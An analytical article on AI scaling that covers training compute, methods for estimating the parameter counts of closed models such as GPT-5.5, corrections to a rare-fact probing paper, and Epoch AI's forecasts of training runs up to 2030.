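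Until 2024 most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. According to Epoch AI, new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though it warns that this factor comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. In its illustrative example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million.

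Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable problems to get an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate many attempts at problems, which is slow and expensive with a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure, since Anthropic's models had been better at programming for some time and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

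The comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The comparison also leaves out any larger model OpenAI may have used to generate GPT-5's training data.

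Reasoning methods improved models at little extra cost because post-training began as a tiny part of the training budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months and be ten times as large after a year. From then on, tripling post-training compute would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year, after which developers would have to increase their total training budgets again.

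### Had pretraining stopped paying?

Many people took GPT-4.5's reception, and then GPT-5's smaller training run, as evidence that making models bigger no longer worked. OpenAI had spent a great deal on GPT-4.5, its largest model, charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it within months. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

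Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took the opposite view at the launch, calling GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm," as The Decoder reported. Chen had an interest in promoting the model, but an outside analysis supports him. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so they probably differ mainly in compute rather than training methods. tmychow measured how their benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute and applied the same relationship to GPT-4. GPT-4.5, trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, did as well as this trend predicted, or better.

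The test isn't conclusive. The tenfold figure is an estimate, and nearly two years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so better data and methods must account for some of the improvement. A trend in Meta's models may not apply to OpenAI's. Still, if pretraining had stopped working, GPT-4.5 should have fallen clearly below the line, and it didn't.

The scaling laws had long predicted only modest gains from a tenfold increase in compute. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, such an increase, well divided between parameters and data, removes about a third of the loss that a better model could still avoid. By 2025, however, developers could get similar or larger gains in mathematics and programming for much less money through reinforcement learning.

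Taking more steps can help a model solve a mathematics problem, but it cannot supply a date or name that the model never learned. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while o3-mini answered only 15%. Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts, so this weakness is less serious in a search engine or an office suite than in a model that works alone.

Longer-run data also suggest that models without reasoning are still improving, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So pretraining was still improving models in 2025, but GPT-4.5 was poor value compared with reasoning models.

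### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

The market research firm Omdia claims that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the finding in late April, and BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) reported it on 25 May.

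At 5% a year, models would have grown by only 28% in five years. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters in 2021, they would reach about 680 billion in 2026. GPT-4's reported total and Mistral Large 4's published 1.05 trillion are both well above that. Omdia may have started from a larger model or averaged over many. It did not explain in its announcement which models it counts, whether it uses total or active parameters, or how it handles models whose developers don't disclose their size.

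The conclusion could depend on how undisclosed model sizes are treated. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories no longer report theirs, so the flat trend may reflect only the developers who still publish. TechInsights (2026), another analyst firm, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. If the estimate were right, the largest models would have grown about 19-fold since Megatron-Turing, or 80% a year. Omdia's 5% is best read as one analyst firm's estimate of an average, which can't rule out a few very large models.

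Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from software tools that run on cheap ordinary processors. Agents were not in wide use until several years after 2021, so they can hardly have started the slowdown. Overtraining and the new scaling law better explain the earlier years. Omdia also found that "small" models now tend to have 7 to 14 billion parameters, up from about 100 million, so they have grown far more than Omdia's figure for the largest models.

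Training compute for frontier language models, by contrast, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. But the models with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch AI notes in its article on GPT-5 that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

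### The return to larger training runs in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI saw its neglect of pretraining as a mistake. Altman told TIME that the company had made missteps and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is right, OpenAI built every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without a completely new base model, which is the model that pretraining produces before any post-training. A new base model need not be larger, and GPT-5.5 takes about as long per token as GPT-5.4 did.

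There is stronger evidence of a larger training run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that the run lasted 90 to 120 days and estimates that it cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

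Going by the leaked figures for GPT-4, Astra's run used four times as many chips for about as long, and a Blackwell chip is roughly seven times as fast as an A100 at the same numerical precision. If both runs reached a similar share of their chips' rated speed, Astra took about 30 times GPT-4's training compute, or some 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be about three times the estimate for GPT-4.5, in line with Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger runs. It would still fall short of the 10²⁷ FLOP that, according to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed to keep up with the earlier GPT models. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count or how it divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the larger training run does not show that the model itself is larger than GPT-4.5.

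## GPT-5.5: estimating the size of a model whose maker does not disclose it

OpenAI has not said how many parameters GPT-5.5 has. Published estimates range from about 1 trillion to about 10 trillion, and most of that spread comes from different ways of scoring the same set of test questions. Outsiders can only send the model requests and observe its answers, speed and price. They can estimate the parameter count from price and speed, or from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly.

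### Price and speed

A model that is fast and cheap to run is probably small. Erdil used speed and price to estimate the size of GPT-4o in December 2024. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens a second for each user, at $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, its predecessor, ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30 per million.

To estimate GPT-4o's size, Erdil calculated what it would cost to run GPT-4, at its leaked size, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour, then repeated the calculation for scaled-down versions of GPT-4. Each version can run at a range of speeds and costs, depending on how many users' requests the operator processes together in a batch. The chips read the parameters from memory once for the whole batch, so a larger batch lowers the cost of each token but makes each user wait longer for it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a version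 with about 200 billion parameters, which became his estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's profit margin, which outsiders don't know. At Erdil's rate, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour. Ignoring revenue from input, it must generate 2.4 million tokens an hour at $10 per million to break even. That is about 670 a second, enough for four to seven users at GPT-4o's speed. If OpenAI charged five times its chip costs, the same server would have to generate about 3,300 tokens a second without slowing down, and only a much smaller model could do that.

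Erdil's guess that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 400 billion parameters depends largely on the assumption that Anthropic charges well above cost. The model ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised operator might be able to run the full-sized GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money.

Newer chips can also make a large model look small, as can quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Price comparisons across several years are therefore nearly useless. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, less than the $60 that OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4, although Astra probably took about 30 times as much compute to train.

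Speed is also better evidence of the number of active parameters than of the total. If GPT-5.5 and the equally fast GPT-5.4 run on similar chips, they probably have similar numbers of active parameters, but GPT-5.5 could have many more experts.

### Counting rare facts

The second method estimates size from what the model has memorised rather than from how OpenAI runs it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. Li works at Pine AI, which makes an AI assistant, and published the first version of the paper in April 2026.

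A model can work out a sum from rules it has learned, but to say that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, it must either have stored that year in training or guess. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits of information. In experiments that Li cites, models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the year alone occupies at least two to five parameters. A better training method cannot compress it much further. Even small models learn common facts, which appear thousands of times in the training text, but a model retains rare facts only if it has enough parameters.

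Li used six reference models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. Each question goes into the tier of the first model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them could answer. For example, a first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, while a seventh-tier question asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, along with a paper, colleague or institution connected with that person.

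A model's score A is the average of its seven tier scores. In the revised version of the paper, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, so ten times as many parameters add 15.9 percentage points. Each tier has its own range of sizes over which scores climb from near zero to near 100%, and the average of seven such curves is close to a straight line. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line backwards:

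N = 10^((A − 0.242)/0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an exponent of 3.67 and an estimated size of about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters. Each extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by about 16%.

For a mixture of experts, N is the total parameter count. Across 41 such models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%. This makes sense if training spreads facts over all the experts, since a question about Maine and one about Canada may use different experts. Part of the gap is a statistical artefact, because the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, which limits how much of the variation in scores they can explain. In the first version of the paper, size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones, a much smaller difference.

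### The Densing Law

This method would fail if newer models could fit more facts into each parameter, because a small new model would then look like a large old one. Other abilities do improve this way. According to the Densing Law, a trend researchers found in benchmark scores, language models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a new model could match an older one twice its size.

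Li tested whether the Densing Law holds for rare facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among these models, doubling the size adds about 4.5 points to the rare-fact score. Under the Densing Law, models of a fixed size should gain the same 4.5 points every three and a half months, or 1.3 points a month. Li fitted the scores to size and release date together and found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models of the same size improved by about 2 points a month.

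This result shows that factual recall is an exception to the Densing Law, but Li goes too far in calling it a falsification. The law describes general benchmarks, and Li accepts that it holds for reasoning. The result has held up in outside checks that controlled for the developer and the model family. It also explains why nobody can infer GPT-5.5's size from its high scores in mathematics or programming.

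### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers reproduced the figure by rerunning the published code, then found two errors behind it.

The more serious problem was in the scoring of wrong answers. A correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost one point. A small model that guesses at everything can therefore score far below zero on the hard tiers. If it gets 5% right and 95% wrong, it scores −90%. According to the paper, negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero.

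That change raised small models' scores the most, because they store fewer facts and guess more often. This lifted the lower end of the fitted line and made it flatter, so the same difference in score meant a larger difference in size. Ten extra points meant 4.8 times as many parameters on the original, flatter line, but only 2.3 times as many on the corrected one.

The other fault was that about 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers, mostly in the hard tiers. Some were about a researcher who shared a name with others in the database, so a model could describe a real person correctly and still lose a point.

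The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 without reasoning had 8.8 trillion parameters. Counting negative scores in full cut the estimate to 1.9 trillion, and also removing the doubtful questions cut it to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open-weight models worse than the original. The two researchers took the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

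The paper's author agreed in a public reply that no single figure was defensible. He listed twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents, and nobody had reviewed them before publication.

### What the revised bands allow

In the revised version, a wrong answer scores zero, so negative scores no longer occur and need no special handling. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%. For GPT-5.5, the paper now gives a central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

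An appendix shows what other scoring rules would have produced with the same answers:

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Variation explained by size | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None occur | 91% | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | Set to zero | 94% | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.25 | Counted in full | 93% | 3.0 trillion |
| −1 | Set to zero | 93% | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | Counted in full | 83% | 1.5 trillion |
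| −2 | Counted in full | 72% | 0.97 trillion |

Li chose a penalty of zero so that nobody could tune the rule to get a number they like. That is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't make 4.7 trillion more accurate than the alternatives. A small penalty fits the open-weight models slightly better and gives 3 to 4 trillion. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models, which GPT-5.5 probably resembles, gives 5.5 trillion.

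Even the wide band is probably too narrow. Li had open-weight models of only two sizes at the top of the range, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 extends the line well past its last known point. The estimate also depends on few questions. A model with perfect scores in the first five tiers and zero in the last two would be estimated at about 930 billion parameters, so everything above that comes from the two hardest tiers, where GPT-5.5 scored 67% and 20%.

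Refusals can distort the estimates even more than the scoring rule does. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which makes it look more than 20 times smaller on Li's line. Li therefore treats the size estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

GPT-4's reported total of 1.8 trillion parameters lies within the band for GPT-5.5, so the band alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is larger. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. If the leak is right, the line understates GPT-4's size by a factor of nearly three. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o, whose score implies about 390 billion parameters, compared with Erdil's figure of 200 billion.

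Comparing models from the same developer should remove some of the error, since they probably share training data and refusal behavior. GPT-5.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.4, which implies about four times as many parameters. Li interprets this as a real increase in size, which may well be right. But the same method estimates GPT-5.4 Pro at 2.2 times the size of GPT-5.4, even though Li's evidence suggests that those two share a base model. Differences in post-training and reasoning can apparently change the estimate by a factor of two.

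Models with the same base often give the same wrong answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave identical wrong answers to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share was always below 10%, about what Li found for models from different companies. This suggests that the base changed each time, which conflicts with The Next Web's report that OpenAI built all of those versions without a completely new base model. But each comparison uses only 11 to 48 questions, and a heavily altered base might produce the same low overlap as a new one, so this evidence is inconclusive.

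A test of memorised text could help narrow the range. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how often models correctly predict the next token in fragments of well-known texts. Bigger models memorise more of these texts, so the results show which of two models is larger and put a conservative lower limit on each one's size. Nikolić found that some developers' models have grown a great deal from one generation to the next, while other developers' models seem to stay below a fixed size.

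### Checking the method against published sizes

Open-weight models show how far the estimates can miss. Li sets the known size of each beside the size that the line predicts:

| Model | Developer | Published total | Estimate from rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 20 billion | 16 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 120 billion | 106 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
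| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | Z.ai | 358 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion | 771 billion |
| GLM-5.1, with reasoning | Z.ai | 754 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | Moonshot | 1.0 trillion | 909 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |

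The method does well on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, but both are far smaller than any plausible GPT-5.5. Across all 93 models, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5, and 86% of the estimates fall within a factor of three. The errors are larger for some of the largest models. The method's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 12 times larger with reasoning than without, although the model's parameters are the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash stores as many facts as the line predicts for a model more than five times its size. If GPT-5.5 stored facts as efficiently, it would have fewer than 900 billion parameters.

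DeepSeek V4 Pro is the largest open-weight model in Li's data, which run to June 2026. Mistral Large 4 came out later but is smaller. So the largest models of known size are no larger than GPT-4 reportedly was in 2023. GPT-5.5 probably has parameters in the low trillions, so it could be about the same size as these models or several times larger.

### The rumoured sizes of GPT-6 models

Much larger numbers circulate for OpenAI's next models. In August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, several Chinese technology outlets reported that it would have 10 trillion parameters. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026) draws on an X account called ChrisGPT and on unnamed people who had described the coming model in July as "about 10T". It is unclear whether "10T" refers to parameters, because the same passage gives the size of an earlier OpenAI base model as about 4 trillion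 tokens.

The article also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would release Astra in August. On 30 August, IT之家's *预估为GPT-6模型* (2026) repeated that Astra might reach 10 trillion parameters, crediting media reports and industry leaks. It added no independent source, so the repetition may make the figure look better supported than it is.

A later figure of 12 trillion parameters concerns a different model. *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* (梦瑶, 2026) traces it to a Discord screenshot that appeared around 29 October. The screenshot shows a notice from a model-tracking program with the name "gpt-6.2-betelgeuse", but no parameter count. Users connected the name with "Bel", a model that an anonymous leaker had described in August as having more than 10 trillion parameters. People claiming inside knowledge then supplied the 12 trillion figure, along with a benchmark score and a price of $20 per million input tokens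 and $100 per million output tokens, twice Astra's.

OpenAI has confirmed neither size, and neither rumour came with a method that anyone could check. Astra's training compute doesn't reveal its total size either. If Astra had 10 trillion parameters and used 5% of them for each token, about the same share as Mistral Large 4, it would have 500 billion active parameters. Training compute of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rough estimate from its chips and training time, would then be enough for 200 trillion tokens. A model with 2 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active, would need the same compute for the same amount of text.

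## Forecasts of training scale and capability to 2030

The most careful forecasts for 2030 predict training compute rather than parameters, because outsiders can estimate the supply of chips and electricity but not the size of a secret model. A parameter forecast also requires assumptions about how developers will use that compute, and those assumptions can change the result about twentyfold.

### A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

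The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024. At that time the largest training runs had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate give

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor.

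Sevilla and colleagues looked for physical limits that would stop this trend before 2030. They concluded that there will probably be enough power, chips and data by then for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They mostly left open whether any company would pay for it.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
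| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Depends on network design | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Sevilla and colleagues expect power to be the first limit developers reach. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the run needed up to 27 megawatts. The projected run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But they expect chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower numerical precision to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. In 2024 all the data centres in the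 United States used about 20 gigawatts.

To see whether one company could get that much power, they projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other computing and 30 to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into a single training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

That leaves little margin. If US capacity reached 80 gigawatts instead of 90, the same calculation would give about 5 gigawatts. The 80% share may also be too high, since Epoch AI later estimated that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Using a third instead of 80% gives just over 3 gigawatts, enough for about 10²⁹ FLOP. However, a company could temporarily move more of its chips to training for a large run.

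Chips are the next limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips with the same total speed. In 2024 manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Sevilla and colleagues expected output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In their middle projection, 100 million H100-equivalents are available for the largest run, five times the number needed.

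Communication delay is a more distant limit. Developers train a model on batches of text and adjust its parameters after each one, so the batches must run in sequence. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, a run on 820 trillion tokens would take about 14 million steps. To finish in nine months, the run could spend at most 1.7 seconds on each step. Chips also have to exchange results at every layer of the network, which takes up to 440 microseconds per layer in each step. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameters, as Sevilla and colleagues assume, a 41-trillion-parameter successor to the 96-layer GPT-3 would have about 600 layers. The delays would then add up to about a quarter of a second per step.

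### How the projection has held up

If training compute had grown fourfold a year from August 2024, the largest run would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026. A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, based on its reported chips and training time, is 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Both are close to the projection, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the largest known run has hardly grown in over a year. Developers disclose so little that larger runs may have gone unnoticed. Compute would have to grow almost fourfold every year to get from the Astra estimate to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

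A shortage of chips partly explains the slow growth after GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. Supply has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million were new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

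Even if sales then stopped growing, the stock would reach about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The same share of the 2029 stock would be 15 to 23 million, roughly enough for the projected run but with little or nothing left to serve customers. Chip supply now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, but putting enough chips in one place is still hard. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, less than a fifth of what the run would take. A developer would probably have to train across several sites, as Google reportedly did with an earlier Gemini model.

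Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, updated the projection about a year after the first report. It puts the largest training run of 2030 at about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, which is a small difference given the ranges in the table. The power estimate changed more, to about 10 gigawatts, which is more than three times as much power per operation as in the first report. Shorter training runs probably explain part of this increase. The first report assumed that runs would become three times as long, while the second cites reports that they have settled at around two months. A developer that takes too long to finish a model risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods.

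### What the compute implies for model size

Under Hoffmann's law, a developer uses about 20 training tokens for each parameter. If N is the number of parameters, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², and so

N = √(2 × 10²⁹ / 120) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³.

The result is a dense model with about 41 trillion parameters, trained on 820 trillion tokens. It would do almost 150 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-4, going by GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters.

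There may not be enough human text to train a model of the projected size. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. Their low estimate is 100 trillion, and their high estimate, which includes private text, is 3,000 trillion. *AI in 2030* gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for public text written by people and says the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the projected compute.

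The web may hold 50% more text by 2030, but much of it is of little use for training. Filtering for FineWeb, a public training collection, removed about 85% of the tokens. If a developer filtered 750 trillion tokens as strictly, about 110 trillion would remain, and the model would have to go through them more than seven times. A model also learns less from repeated text than from new text. Images and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, based on a rough guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video. It is unclear how much they would improve a model's use of language.

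Such a model would also be too expensive for most products. Erdil calculated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion total parameters, could probably run at $3,000 per million output tokens. That version would use about 14 trillion parameters per token, only a third as many as the dense 41-trillion-parameter model. At that price, using a reasoning model to answer one question in a word processor would cost $30 if it wrote 10,000 tokens. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would beat the larger ones by reasoning for longer, because most customers have limited budgets.

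A developer could spend the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in very different ways:

| Use of the compute | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal training | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |
| Half on generating synthetic data, half on training | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Overtraining at 200 tokens per parameter | 13 trillion | 2,600 trillion |
| A small model, trained mostly by reinforcement learning | 2 trillion | 100 trillion in pretraining, about 12,000 trillion in reinforcement learning |

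The row for synthetic data uses an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that generating good training text would take about as much compute as training on it. In their example, an existing model writes out intermediate steps. Each answer then takes ten times as much compute to generate, but is about as good as one from a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer trains a new model on those answers. Sevilla and colleagues call the calculation very speculative. The method works best where a program can check the answers, and a model trained on too much generated text may get worse.

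Overtraining needs even more text. The 2,600 trillion tokens in the table are about five times the estimated size of the indexed web, so overtraining alone cannot shrink the model much at this scale.

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens during training. The table's last row counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it. In that row, pretraining would take less than 1% of the compute. A developer would still need enough problems that are difficult, useful and easy to check, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning keeps improving models at anything like this scale.

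All four runs use the same compute, but the largest model has 20 times as many active parameters as the smallest. Even if Epoch AI's compute projection is exactly right, the best model of 2030 could be smaller than some of today's models are estimated to be.

### Erdil's two forecasts about size

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples and thought they would match GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it.

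Published sizes are evidence against this forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3 of April 2025 has 235 billion parameters, and the Kimi K2 models have about 1 trillion, compared with 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4. The leading closed models are harder to judge. GPT-4.5 was probably larger than GPT-4, but GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5 and could be larger or smaller than GPT-4. Li's test of rare facts doesn't settle whether the newer models are larger. Li's estimate for GPT-5.4, a little over 1 trillion parameters, is below GPT-4's leaked size but above Li's estimate for GPT-4. The forecast looks doubtful, but nobody can check it without the closed models' sizes.

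His other forecast gave a 60% probability that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold in three years, a period that ends around mid-2028 and is now half over. If the 2025 generation reached about GPT-4's size, tenfold growth would mean 18 trillion parameters. The highest figures in circulation are lower, so the forecast is holding so far: 10 trillion in TechInsights' estimate for Claude Mythos 5, 12 trillion in the rumour about OpenAI's next model, and 15 trillion at the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5. If the 2025 generation had only 1 trillion parameters, however, some of those figures would already exceed tenfold growth.

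The scaling laws suggest that tenfold was a sensible threshold. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows 64- to 125-fold in three years. Under Hoffmann's law, parameters grow with the square root of compute, so they would increase 8- to 11-fold. Since developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning and overtraining, parameters should grow more slowly. On this reasoning, 60% was slightly too cautious.

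### What the capabilities index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is from the full set of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the record-holders that Epoch AI lists, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Release | Score | Interval |
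|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI later put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with less than 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

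The index has risen since 2024 by several times the width of the intervals, which is good evidence that progress sped up. It is weak evidence about which of two leading models is better, since the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely.

A model can score higher without being larger. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters according to its name, scores 145. Llama 3.1 405B, released less than two years earlier, scores 129. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, about as much as the record rises in two and a half months, and much of that gain probably comes from extra inference compute.

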